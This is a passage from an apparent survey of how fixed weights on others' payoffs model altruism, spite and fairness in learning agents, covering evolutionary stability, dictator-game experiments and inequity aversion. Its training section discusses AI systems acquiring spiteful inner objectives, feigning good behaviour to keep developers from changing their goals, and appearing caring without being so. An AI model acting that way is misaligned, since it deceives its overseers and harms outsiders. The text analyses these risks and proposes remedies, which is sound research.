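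The strongest case for LASE comes from an experiment in which one agent joined three selfish learners in Cleanup. An agent with a constant weight of 1 did all the cleaning and received nothing, while the selfish agents ate. A LASE agent's gifts taught one of the selfish agents to clean, and the LASE agent could then eat apples too. The group's total reward was similar with either agent. When LASE faced agents with fixed behaviour, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always tried to eat. Under LASE's formula, though, a perfectly predictable cleaner would receive no gifts, because its cleaning would never be a surprise.

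An agent with a constant weight is open to exploitation that an agent with an adjustable weight can avoid. However, the designer knows what the constant-weight agent is trying to maximise, and the agent does not have to estimate how every action of every other agent affects it. A designer can also add a constant weight to her own agent without changing how anybody else's agent learns. LASE, by contrast, can influence selfish agents only if their training counts its gifts as reward, which their designers have to agree to.

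## Which weights do evolution and training select for?

A weight can also arise without a designer choosing it. If agents differ in their weights and those with higher payoffs become more common, selection will spread some weights and eliminate others. Selection often favors selfishness, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff tends to be best at obtaining it. But it may not do so when other agents can see what an agent cares about and adjust their behavior in response.

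### Weights that pay

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which agents act to maximise V but selection depends only on u. In the standard version, agents from a large population meet in random pairs, see each other's weights, and play the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each maximises its own V. A weight then spreads or declines according to its owners' payoffs u. Imitation can have the same effect as genetic inheritance, for example when firms copy their most profitable rivals. A weight is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, rare agents with a different weight do worse and die out.

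The usual example is a game in which each agent i chooses a number aᵢ, such as how much to produce, and receives

uᵢ = aᵢ(e·aⱼ + m − aᵢ)

Here m is a positive constant, and e is the externality, which determines how one agent's action affects the other's payoff. When one agent does more, the other gains if e is positive and loses if e is negative. With e = −1 and m = 1, the game is the market described earlier, in which two firms produce at no cost and the price is 1 minus their total output.

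Agent 1 maximises V₁ = u₁ + αu₂. At its best action, a small change makes no difference to V₁, so

m + e·a₂ − 2a₁ + αe·a₂ = 0

Solving for a₁ gives its reply to whatever agent 2 does:

a₁ = [m + e(1 + α)a₂]/2

If both agents have the same weight, both choose a = m/(2 − e(1 + α)). Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used this approach to ask whether selection favours altruism, and Alex Possajennikov later showed that exactly one weight is stable in this game:

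α* = e/(2 − e)

The stable weight is therefore positive when e is positive and negative when e is negative. With m = 1, the payoffs per agent are:

| Externality e | Stable weight α* | Payoff if both are selfish | Payoff at the stable weight | Payoff if both have α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.33 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
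| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.99 | 2.50 |

Selection makes both agents better off than selfish agents when e is positive and worse off when e is negative. Neither case produces the highest shared payoff, which requires a weight of 1.

### Why a visible weight changes the other's reply

A weight works as a commitment. In the two-firm market, two selfish firms each produce 0.333. If one of them acquires a weight of −1/3, it will want to produce more, and its rival can see this. The rival's best reply to higher output is to produce less, so the spiteful firm ends up at 0.4 and the selfish one at 0.3. These are the payoffs for each combination of weights, with firm 1's first:

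| | Firm 2 is selfish | Firm 2 has α = −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 is selfish** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.090, 0.120 |
| **Firm 1 has α = −1/3** | 0.120, 0.090 | 0.094, 0.094 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the choice is between weights instead of actions. A firm earns more by being spiteful whatever the other firm's weight is, but when both are spiteful, both earn less than if neither were.

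With e = 0.5, the same process favours altruism. An agent with a weight of 1/3 does more than a selfish agent would, and its partner responds by doing more too. Paired with a selfish partner, the altruist receives 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 it would receive if it were selfish. The partner gains much more, receiving 0.465, but in a large population the altruist still does better than most selfish agents, because they meet each other and receive 0.444.

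The formula for α* follows from the same reasoning. If agent 1 does slightly more, agent 2 changes its own action by e(1 + α)/2 times as much. That reply changes agent 1's payoff by e·a₁ × e(1 + α)/2, but agent 1 ignores this when it maximises V₁, because in a Nash equilibrium each agent takes the other's action as given. What it does count is αe·a₂, the effect of its action on agent 2 multiplied by its weight. In a pair with equal actions, the two amounts match if

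α = e(1 + α)/2

which rearranges to α = e/(2 − e). An agent with this weight does what a purely selfish agent would do if it could move first and anticipate the other's reply.

The stable weight equals the slope of the other agent's reply, and the same calculation gives this result for other games with smooth payoffs and identical roles. The weight is therefore positive if the other agent responds to more by doing more (strategic complements) and negative if it responds by doing less (strategic substitutes). Bester and Güth conclude that altruism and self-interest depend on the context. In the externality game, e determines both the slope of the reply and whether an agent's action helps or harms the other, but in other games an action can harm the other agent and still lead it to do more, or help it and lead it to do less. Suppose each of two states feels threatened by the other's weapons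 and arms more in response. A state with a positive weight on its rival's payoff would buy fewer weapons, the rival would then cut back as well, and both would be safer. If two neighbours maintain a shared road and each does less when the other does more, a neighbour benefits from having a negative weight, even though the work of each helps both.

### When others cannot see the weight

All this depends on agents seeing each other's weights. Suppose one firm in the selfish market has a hidden weight of −1/3. Its rival expects a selfish firm and keeps producing 0.333. The spiteful firm produces 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 it would have earned if it were selfish. A hidden weight cannot change the other agent's response, so it only moves the agent away from its own best action.

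Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, find that selfish preferences are stable in a large set of environments if agents cannot observe one another's preferences. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, shows that only selfish preferences are stable under this condition in games with payoffs much like those above. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya also find that selection leads agents to the Nash equilibrium of the original payoffs unless they have information about each other's preferences.

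A non-zero weight may spread even if rivals see it only some of the time. Suppose a firm knows whether its rival has seen its weight. With a weight of −1/3, the firm gains 0.009 when the rival has seen it and loses 0.003 when the rival has not. In a selfish population, a firm with this weight therefore gains on average if rivals see it a little over a quarter of the time.

Visible weights also create an incentive to fake them. A selfish firm that looks spiteful still induces its rival to cut production to 0.3. It can then produce 0.35, its best reply to 0.3, and earn 0.1225 instead of the 0.12 that a truly spiteful firm gets. If enough firms do this, rivals will stop cutting production in response to apparent spite. Agents who meet repeatedly can learn each other's preferences from what they do, which is the usual defence of visibility, but this defence is weaker when the agents know that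 others are watching.

Altruistic weights that other agents cannot observe can survive if agents with the same weight meet more often than they would by chance, because an altruist's help then tends to go to other altruists. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) finds that migration between generations determines whether selfish or other-regarding preferences evolve. If offspring stay near their parents, neighbours are more likely to share a disposition. Such sorting can also favour a Kantian preference, which is not a weight on anyone's payoff.

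*Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos, 2024) shows that selection can favour hidden departures from selfishness even without sorting, when agents make mistakes in judging which action has the higher payoff. Suppose cooperating usually brings an agent a large gain and occasionally a small loss. An agent that misjudges these cases may do better if it also likes cooperating for its own sake, because it will miss fewer large gains while taking only a few more small losses. This advantage disappears if agents never misjudge their payoffs. The taste that evolves in this model is a constant bonus for taking an action, regardless of how much the other agent receives, but an observer could easily mistake it for a positive weight.

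### Fixed actions and secret handshakes

Even with full visibility, the result of selection depends on which strategies are available. The standard model assumes that every agent plays its best reply given its weight. In the two-firm market, this assumption makes a selfish firm exploitable, because its rival can become spiteful and rely on it to produce less in response. The selfish firm could protect itself by always producing 0.333, whatever its rival's weight.

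*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) adds such fixed-action agents to the model. No strategy is then evolutionarily stable, but some are neutrally stable, meaning that rare newcomers cannot do better than the existing population but may do equally well, and so can become common by chance. One neutrally stable strategy always plays the selfish equilibrium action, and another has the weight α* and chooses its replies according to that weight.

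For example, in a population with weights of −1/3, every firm produces 0.375. A firm that always produces 0.375 receives the same payoff as the rest, so it can spread by luck. But if such firms take over, a selfish firm that adapts to its rivals can produce 0.3125 and receive 0.098, more than the 0.094 the others receive when they meet each other. A population with non-zero weights can therefore still persist in the model, but the model no longer predicts that it will.

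The standard model also allows only utility functions with a constant weight. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya drop this restriction and find that, among agents that can see each other's preferences, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that cannot be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Their proof covers games with a finite number of actions. The argument relies on what Arthur Robson called the secret handshake. For an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, any action is a best reply. Among firms with weights of −1/3, such an agent produces 0.375 as they do and receives 0.094. When two such agents meet, both produce 0.25 and receive 0.125. They do as well as the incumbents when they meet them and better among themselves, so they spread. The same argument applies to a population with weights of 1/3 in the game with e = 0.5, because those agents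 also fall short of the best shared payoff.

Letting agents choose their partners doesn't select for a single weight across all games, even though agents that cooperate well could seek each other out. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither selfish agents nor agents with a weight of 1 prevail in every game. Intermediate weights don't prevail in every game either, since agents that have them can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium just as selfish agents can.

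### What complexity costs change

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that these objections leave out the disadvantage of using a complicated strategy. An agent that works out a reply to every opponent has to do more work than one that always takes the same action. If this extra work reduces its fitness at all, the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium action regardless of the opponent. At first, this seems to count further against selection for altruism or spite.

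However, agents face many different games, and an agent with fixed actions needs to learn a suitable action for each. An agent with a weight needs to learn only one number, α, which it can use to calculate its action in every game, though the same α will not be ideal for all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize each agent for every separate number its strategy uses, and add a penalty of 0.00001 for agents that calculate their replies. In their first simulation the penalty per number is 0.001, so the total penalty is 0.002 for a strategy with two fixed actions and 0.00101 for a strategy with a weight.

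DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two versions of the externality game. In each of 30 rounds, an agent usually switched to whatever strategy would earn it the most against a randomly chosen member of the population, after subtracting the charges. Occasionally it switched to a random strategy instead, though not in the last rounds. They say this procedure models agents learning over their lifetimes better than it models genetic inheritance.

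When half of the games had almost no externality, the weight that evolved depended on the other half. Strong positive externalities led to altruism and strong negative ones to spite, while externalities between −0.1 and 0.1 produced weights close to zero. In one case the two games were so similar that the agents stopped using weights and played the same fixed action in both.

When equal numbers of games had positive (e = 0.5) and negative (e = −0.5) externalities, the agents became slightly altruistic. This may be partly because the stable weight for the positive game alone (0.33) is further from zero than the weight for the negative game alone (−0.20). When the negative externality was strong (−0.75) and the positive one weak (0.05), the population became spiteful even if only a small minority of games had the negative externality. Increasing their share beyond about 10 per cent hardly changed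 the weight. The reverse happened when the positive externality was the strong one. Agents may therefore treat others in ordinary interactions according to what they learn in a few high-stakes ones.

Whether these weights benefited the agents depended on the mix of games. With a charge of 0.0015 per number, every mixture of games at e = 0.5 and e = −0.5 led to a population with a non-zero weight. When at most 70 per cent of the games had negative externalities, total payoffs were the highest observed for that mixture. At 90 per cent, they were nearly the lowest.

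These simulations only partly restore the original result. DiGiovanni and colleagues raised the penalty per number until populations almost always settled on a weight, so the simulations show which weight evolves if the penalty is high enough, but not whether real penalties are that high. They acknowledge that a penalty 100 or more times the one for calculating replies might look unrealistic. They answer that an agent incurs the penalty for its general ability to reason only once, but incurs a further penalty for each rule of thumb it learns and for recognising when to use it. A penalty of 0.001 is also less than half a per cent of what an agent earns per game when externalities are weak, which helps their case.

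Penalizing complexity also works against the secret handshake, because an agent that imitates strangers and cooperates with its own kind has to tell them apart. In a single game, any extra penalty for this prevents such agents from displacing a population that plays the selfish equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect the same across several games but did not prove or simulate it.

### Rewards for being ahead

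Selection has so far depended on how much an agent receives. Developers who train several agents together may instead keep those that outperform the others. Harming a competitor then helps an agent as much as improving its own performance.

Suppose a training program scores each of n agents by its lead over the average of the others:

uᵢ − [1/(n − 1)] × (sum of the others' payoffs)

This is the formula for V with a weight of −1/(n − 1) on each other agent. The weight is −1 with two agents, −0.25 with five and −0.01 with 101. Weights of this size make any game zero-sum, even if the task itself is not. Each weight is tiny in a large group, but the incentive to harm everyone at once does not shrink as the group grows. An agent that gives up 1 to reduce every other agent's payoff by 2 raises its lead by 1, whether it has one competitor or a hundred.

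Keeping only the highest scorer has a similar effect, but no constant weight describes it. If three agents have scores of 10, 9 and 2, the agent with 9 can become the highest scorer by lowering the leader's score by 2, but gains nothing from harming the agent in last place.

Relative performance matters in small populations even if nobody rewards it deliberately. In the game with e = 0.5, the lone altruist receives 0.446 and each selfish partner receives 0.465 from meeting it. In a large population, those encounters are too rare to matter. But in a group of 12 or fewer where everyone meets everyone else, those encounters raise the selfish agents' average payoff above the altruist's, and altruism begins to die out. Mohlin and Rigos note that spite may arise in small populations because relative payoffs matter there.

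Competition between groups can select for altruism within a group and spite towards its rival. *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) finds that the two can evolve together, under a definition of stability designed for finite populations. A company that trained teams of agents against each other and kept the winning team might create similar pressures, even if it intended neither altruism nor spite.

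### How training could produce spite

An AI system may come to pursue something other than the score it was trained on. Macé and colleagues call what the system actually pursues its inner objective. The distinction resembles the one between V and u, with training in the role of selection. They propose four ways in which training could give a system a spiteful inner objective:

- **Commitment.** Other agents may give way to a system that seems willing to bear the costs of a conflict, so training rewards the spite that makes it seem willing. The spiteful firm above benefits in this way.
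- **A shortcut to a high score.** If training keeps whichever agent comes first, or uses many zero-sum games, a desire to harm competitors leads directly to success, even if it has no effect on how they behave.
- **Imitation.** A system that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate when it does them no good. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how far the other side's gain must be their own loss.
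- **Faulty generalisation.** A system may learn a motive that works in training and then apply it too widely. For example, agents might keep each other cooperating by threatening to punish any defection forever. If nobody defects during training, the threat is never carried out, so training does nothing to correct its severity.

Game theory supports two of these routes. Commitment can favour spite in the two-firm market, and a reward for being ahead is itself a negative weight. This is not yet evidence that a neural network will adopt such a weight as its goal and keep it in other situations. Macé and colleagues present all four routes as hypotheses and list concrete tests for spite as future work. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that learning agents trained together may develop altruism or spite because training methods often favour simple strategies, but their simulated agents are small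 sets of numbers, not neural networks. The neural network experiments in the previous section gave agents their social preferences in advance or built the rule for sharing into their training, so they cannot show which weights would have emerged from training on each agent's own payoff.

The commitment route works only if other agents recognise the spite, so hidden weights lose their advantage. A developer worried about this route would need to know how well agents in training can tell what the others want. The other three routes don't require this recognition, so hiding the agents' preferences from one another would not block them.

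### Changing what training selects

Macé and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could select agents for absolute rather than relative performance, or replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove environments with strategic substitutes, such as games resembling Chicken, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses. For systems that learn from human examples, developers could tell the people providing them how to handle conflicts, and could filter out vindictive behaviour. Some zero-sum training may be worth keeping because certain safety methods depend on it, such as debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a judge.

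Another remedy is to reward agents for benefiting others, but the weight that selection produces may differ from the weight in the reward. In the two-firm market, selection on a firm's own payoff leads to a weight of −1/3. If a developer instead scores each agent on u₁ + wu₂, then by the same calculation w must be 0.5 for selection to settle on a weight of zero. A developer who set w = 0.5 and expected moderately altruistic agents would get selfish ones, because the concern for others in the score only offsets the advantage of commitment. The selected weight equals w only at w = 1. These results assume that the agents see one another's weights and that training can change those weights freely, which may not be true of any real system.

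Penalising every harmful act would be too crude, because an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit. Macé and colleagues want tests that distinguish spite from punishment meant to deter. They also want evidence that less spiteful systems perform about as well, because developers under pressure may otherwise not adopt the remedies.

It is also uncertain whether such changes would last in a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. If the motives a system acquires early shape its final goals, removing spite from early training could have a lasting effect, provided developers can predict which motives a given environment teaches. If early motives have little effect on final goals, the choice of scoring rule may still matter. But a system that has learned to behave well only to keep developers from changing its real goals would score well under any rule, so changing the rule would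 have little effect on those goals.

### Competition between developers

Selection also takes place outside training, when companies decide which systems to deploy and copy. One argument is that this will favour selfish AI even if some developers build altruistic systems. Systems vary, companies copy the ones that succeed, and the systems with the fewest scruples have the most options. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. As companies hand over more decisions to AI to stay competitive, people have fewer chances to correct the result. Software can also go through many generations in the time biological evolution needs for one.

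In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system is trying to achieve, and does not mean α = 0. A system with a weight of 1 on its owner's payoff and zero on everyone else's could spread quickly and still do great harm to outsiders. The argument relies on analogies with animals and on the incentives of companies, and no one has tested it by measuring the weights of competing AI systems.

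The externality game shows that competition need not favour a weight of zero. If agents respond to goodwill by doing more themselves, a visibly altruistic agent can receive higher payoffs than a selfish one, which would give companies a reason to copy it. But the people most affected by an agent may have no way to respond to it. Customers can stop using an agent that treats them badly, but someone who isn't a customer and breathes the pollution from a factory it runs doesn't have that option. Even customers can reward only the goodwill they can see, so a company may earn more from an agent that merely appears to care about them.

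## Can a fixed weight represent concern for equality?

An agent with a fixed weight places the same value on an extra unit for another agent whether that agent has more or less than it does. Many people behave differently when they divide money with a stranger. They give exactly half, although no fixed weight makes half the single best choice.

### Dividing a sum

In the dictator game, one agent (the dictator) decides how to divide a sum, and the other has to take what it gets. Suppose the sum is 10 and the dictator keeps x. Its subjective utility is

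V₁ = x + α(10 − x) = 10α + (1 − α)x

If α is below 1, the dictator's utility rises with x, the amount kept, so the dictator keeps everything. If α is above 1, utility falls with x, so the dictator gives everything away. If α is exactly 1, every division is equally good. An even split is therefore never the only best choice.

In laboratory dictator games, the two most common gifts are nothing and half, and fixed weights can't explain the gifts of half. The average gift, which is between 10 and 25 per cent of the sum according to a survey by Fehr and Schmidt (2006), *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, is consistent with fixed weights, since a fifth of dictators could have weights above 1 and give everything.

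Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, made the test sharper by varying the cost of giving. Each of their 176 students divided tokens in eight or eleven problems, and a token could be worth more to one person than to the other. Here is what three kinds of dictator would do with 60 tokens, along with what the students did:

| | Tokens passed if worth 1 to the dictator, 2 to the other | Tokens passed if worth 2 to the dictator, 1 to the other |
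|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 0 | 0 |
| **Wants the highest total** | 60 | 0 |
| **Wants equal payoffs** | 20 | 40 |
| **Students' average** | 19.4 | 12.7 |

A dictator with a fixed weight α passes every token in the first problem if α is above 1/2, and in the second if α is above 2. It therefore never passes more tokens in the second problem, where it gives up more for each unit the recipient gains. A dictator who wants equal payoffs passes twice as many tokens in the second problem as in the first, because each token adds less to the recipient's payoff.

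Forty students (23 per cent) always kept everything, which fits a weight of zero. Eleven (6 per cent) gave the tokens to whoever got more from them, which fits a weight of about 1. When tokens were worth the same to both, six of these eleven kept them all, one gave them all away, and the rest split them evenly at least once. Another 25 students (14 per cent) equalised the payoffs every time, which no fixed weight can explain. The remaining 100 matched none of the three patterns exactly. Assigning each of them to the nearest pattern classifies 47 per cent of the whole sample as selfish, 30 per cent as favouring equality and 22 per cent as favouring the highest total.

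Confusion alone doesn't explain why some students don't fit a fixed weight. Andreoni and Miller checked whether each student's choices could have come from some stable preference. A student would contradict themselves by choosing A when B was available, then later choosing B when A was available and would have left tokens to spare. Only 18 students broke any consistency rule, and only three of them by more than a small margin. In the version with eight problems, about 78 per cent of students would have broken a rule if they had chosen at random.

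### Two weights and a switch

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion, a dislike of receiving less, or more, than others. It has an envy parameter a and a guilt parameter b:

V₁ = u₁ − a(u₂ − u₁) if agent 2 has more

V₁ = u₁ − b(u₁ − u₂) if agent 1 has more

Fehr and Schmidt assume that b lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than a, so being behind bothers the agent at least as much as being ahead. Collecting terms shows that when agent 1 is behind, it maximises (1 + a)u₁ − au₂, which is equivalent to giving u₂ a weight of −a/(1 + a). When it is ahead, it maximises (1 − b)u₁ + bu₂, and the weight is b/(1 − b). With a = 1 and b = 0.6, values that they assumed for 30 per cent of people, the weight is −0.5 towards someone richer and 1.5 towards someone poorer.

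This is how three dictators value some of the ways to divide 10:

| Dictator keeps | Fixed α = 0.5 | a = 1, b = 0.4 | a = 1, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | −10 | −10 |

If b is above 1/2, a dictator who keeps most of the sum is ahead and has a weight above 1, so it gives money away until the payoffs are equal. Its weight then turns negative and it stops. If b is below 1/2, it keeps everything. The formula therefore produces the two most common gifts, half and nothing, but it does not easily explain gifts of 2 or 3 out of 10. Only a dictator with b at exactly 1/2 would give those amounts, and it would be equally satisfied with an even split or with keeping everything.

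With more than two agents, Fehr and Schmidt divide both penalties by the number of other agents. A dictator with b = 0.6 splits evenly with one stranger but keeps everything if there are three. Giving 1 to a single stranger narrows the gap by 2, which adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the dictator's utility, more than the 1 given up. With three strangers, giving 1 to one of them narrows that gap by 2 and the other two by 1 each. The average gap shrinks by 4/3, which adds only 0.8, less than the 1 given up. The dictator would share with three strangers only if b were above 0.75.

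### Do people mind being behind?

An even split does not require envy. It requires only a weight above 1 when the dictator is ahead and below 1 when it is behind. Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, propose a formula in which both weights can be positive. The agent cares about its own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, and the total:

V₁ = (1 − g)u₁ + g[h × lower payoff + (1 − h)(u₁ + u₂)]

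Here g is the importance of everything besides the agent's own payoff, and h is the share of g placed on the payoff of whoever has less. The implied weight is g/(1 − gh) when agent 1 is ahead and g(1 − h) when it is behind. At g = 0.8 and h = 0.5, these are 1.33 and 0.4. An agent with these weights splits a sum evenly, but it would also give up a little of its own payoff to help someone richer, which an inequity-averse agent would never do.

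Charness and Rabin tested the difference in a set of 29 short games with 467 participants. In three of the choices, the person deciding had no reason to feel well or badly treated by the other:

| Options for the person deciding | What they chose |
|---|---|
| 400 each, or 375 for oneself and 750 for the other | About 50% chose 375 and 750 |
| 400 each, or 400 for oneself and 750 for the other | 69% chose 400 and 750 |
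| 200 for oneself and 800 for the other, or nothing for either | All 36 chose 200 and 800 |

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, nobody should give up 25 to fall 375 behind. A spread of fixed weights accounts for the first two rows well enough, since any weight above 0.07 justifies the sacrifice in the first row. In the third row, the Fehr–Schmidt formula implies that anyone with a above 1/3 should prefer that both get nothing. If 30 per cent of people had a = 1, about 11 of the 36 should have chosen nothing for both.

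Charness and Rabin estimate that at most a third of people act as though they dislike being behind. That may be an overestimate, because someone who prefers 400 each in the second row could have a negative weight on everybody, rich or poor. However, they warn that their results may understate inequity aversion. Still, the results suggest that concern for the total is more common than a wish to hold back those who have more, at least when nobody has provoked retaliation.

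*Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences* by Cox and Sadiraj (2005) gives stronger evidence against all of these formulas. Dictator and recipient each began with $10, and the recipient got three dollars for every dollar the dictator sent. Sending any money left the dictator with less than the recipient, yet 19 of 30 dictators did so. An agent with a fixed weight would send all $10 if α were above 1/3 and nothing if it were below, but about half of the dictators sent something in between. Two weights with a switch at equality can't explain this either, because the dictator is behind from the first dollar sent, so the same weight applies to every dollar.

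In another of their experiments, dictators chose between payoffs for a group of four. The dictator's own payoff and the lowest payoff in the group were the same in every option, but one option had the highest total. Only 5 of 33 chose it, though anyone who put the same positive weight on each of the others' payoffs would have chosen it. In a third experiment, the dictator's own payoff and the total were the same in every option, and only 2 of 32 chose the option best for the poorest member. Cox and Sadiraj conclude that the weight must change gradually. In their own formula, each additional unit another person receives counts for less, and people who have less than the dictator count at least as much as those who have more.

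Envy, where it exists, also seems to be gradual. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students a fixed allocation of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for someone else, and let them set the value of a token anywhere from 0 to 10 cents. A lower value narrows the gap but costs both people money. Eight students chose a lower value at least once, mostly when they were behind. A fixed weight and the Fehr–Schmidt formula both make V proportional to the value of a token here, so a student envious enough to lower the value should have set it to zero, but only one ever did. With 10 tokens against 130, those who lowered the value set it at 5 cents on average.

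### Tossing a coin for a prize

Suppose a parent has one indivisible ticket and two children who would each get a payoff of 10 from it, and the parent puts the same weight α on both children's payoffs. Giving the ticket to either child is worth 10α to the parent. Tossing a coin for it is also worth 10α, because each child has a half chance of getting it. If the parent put more weight on one child, giving that child the ticket would be better than tossing. With fixed weights, the coin toss is therefore never the only best choice, just as the even split never was.

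Many people would nevertheless rather toss the coin. In the standard example, from Diamond (1967), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, and Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a parent or planner strictly prefers a toss to giving the prize to either party. An experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni provides some support. They offered 60 people one euro for themselves, one euro for the Red Cross, or an even chance of each, and 25 per cent chose the even chance. Someone with a fixed weight would be willing to choose it only if they valued the two uses of the euro exactly equally.

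A defender of fixed weights could say that the payoffs are incomplete. If a child who is passed over without a toss feels slighted, and this lowers the child's payoff by 2, then handing over the ticket is worth 8α and the toss is worth 10α, so the toss now scores higher under a fixed weight. This reply works only if the loser minds how they lost. It gives no reason to toss a coin between two delivery robots, or between two strangers who will never learn how the decision was made.

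### Fairness before and after the draw

The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't automatically favour the coin either. Saito's *Social Preferences under Risk* (2013) describes two brothers, one of whom finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can go secretly and feel guilty, or toss a coin with his brother and risk feeling envious. The toss gives both brothers the same chance of getting the ticket, but afterwards one has it and the other has nothing.

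One can apply a fairness formula to the outcomes after the draw and average the results, or average the payoffs first and apply the formula to the averages. Suppose the ticket is worth 1 to each brother, and add a gamble in which either both get a ticket or neither does:

| | a = 1, b = 0.6, judged after the draw | a = 1, b = 0.6, judged before the draw | Fixed α = 0.5, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
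| Keep the ticket | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for it | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Toss a coin: both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the brother judges fairness after the draw, tossing for the ticket is worse than keeping it, because the toss always ends in inequality. If he judges it before the draw, tossing for the ticket is better than keeping it, but he is then indifferent between the two tosses, even though the second can never leave either of them envious. With a fixed weight, both calculations give the same answer, and neither kind of fairness affects it.

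Fudenberg and Levine (2011) show in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* that other formulas have the same conflict. Under expected utility theory's independence principle, if you like A at least as much as B, you must also like a coin toss between A and some third outcome at least as much as a toss between B and that outcome. Suppose you like 8 for yourself and 5 for me at least as much as 7 each. Now suppose a coin toss gives you 1,000 and me nothing on heads, and one of these divisions on tails. You might well prefer 7 each on tails, to make up for my bad luck on heads. This preference reflects concern for fairness before the draw, and it violates independence. Any formula applied only to outcomes after the draw obeys independence, so it cannot represent this concern. Fudenberg and Levine apply the result to the formulas of Fehr and Schmidt, Charness and Rabin, and Andreoni and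 Miller, among others.

Judging only before the draw has its own cost, which is the indifference between the two tosses in the table. Fudenberg and Levine prove that an agent can't combine all of the following, provided its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C):

- It prefers some gamble in which both parties do well or badly together to one in which their fortunes are opposite.
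- It doesn't care which outcome goes with heads and which with tails.
- It ranks gambles over its own payoff without regard to whether the other party wins at the same time.

An agent that cares about fairness after the draw must therefore give up the last of these, unless it prefers one side of the coin to the other. Its attitude to a gamble with its own money then depends on who else wins.

Saito accepts these drawbacks and combines the two calculations, giving weight d to fairness before the draw and 1 − d to fairness after it. For the brother in the table, tossing for the ticket is worth 0.5d − 0.3(1 − d), while keeping it is worth 0.4. He therefore tosses only if d is at least 0.875, which means he cares far more about equal chances than about equal outcomes. Saito also shows how to measure a, b and d from choices, and proves that the formula follows from five conditions on preferences.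 One condition is that the agent must like a gamble at least as much as another if it is at least as fair both before and after the draw.

An agent that cares about chances faces a further problem when it acts over time. Suppose the parent tosses the coin and the first child wins. If the parent then reconsiders, the options are the same as before, and another toss looks better than handing over the ticket. To stop tossing, the parent has to remember that the second child already had a chance. A fixed-weight agent avoids this problem because it had no reason to toss the coin.

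### When one weight is close enough

Levine defended linear weights as an approximation for small stakes. For a formula without a sudden switch, the defence has some force, because a smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short distance. Andreoni and Miller's estimates give an idea of how short it has to be. They grouped the 100 students who matched no pattern exactly by the pattern they came closest to, and fitted each group with a smooth formula of the kind that Wei and colleagues later used for learning agents. Their estimates imply the following weights on the other person's payoff:

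| Group | Own payoff three times the other's | Equal payoffs | Own payoff a third of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to selfish | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Closest to equal payoffs | 2.33 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Closest to the highest total | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

In the first and last groups, the weight changes by a factor of just over two across the whole range, so a fixed weight would predict most of their choices between two outcomes, such as cooperating or defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the middle group, the weight changes nineteenfold, so a single number would describe that group poorly.

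Treating a nearly constant weight as fixed can still be misleading when an agent is free to choose any division. With a fixed weight of 0.74, a dictator would keep the whole sum, but the formula fitted to the last group predicts that they would give away 28 per cent. A small change in the weight can move the best choice from keeping everything to sharing part of the sum.

If the weight switches suddenly at equality, smaller stakes don't make a fixed weight a better approximation. A dictator with b = 0.6 splits a cent as evenly as a million dollars, if it can. A fixed weight does work when all the options lie on the same side of equality. Suppose this dictator already has 100, the other agent has 20, and there is 10 to divide. The dictator stays ahead however it divides the 10, so it acts exactly like an agent with a fixed weight of 1.5 and gives all 10 away. If the other agent starts with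 95, the dictator gives 7.5 and keeps 2.5, which leaves both with 102.5.

These examples count what the agents had before the game. Laboratory subjects mostly seem to ignore this, splitting ten dollars with a stranger as though both had arrived with nothing. Whether a stake is small enough for a fixed weight therefore depends on which payoffs the agent compares. If it compares only shares of the sum being divided, no stake is small enough. A designer who wants an agent to care about equality has to decide when to start counting payoffs, whether at the beginning of the task, the day or the agent's working life. A fixed weight doesn't require this decision, because adding a constant to anyone's payoff doesn't change the agent's choices.

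## Can a fixed weight represent reciprocity?

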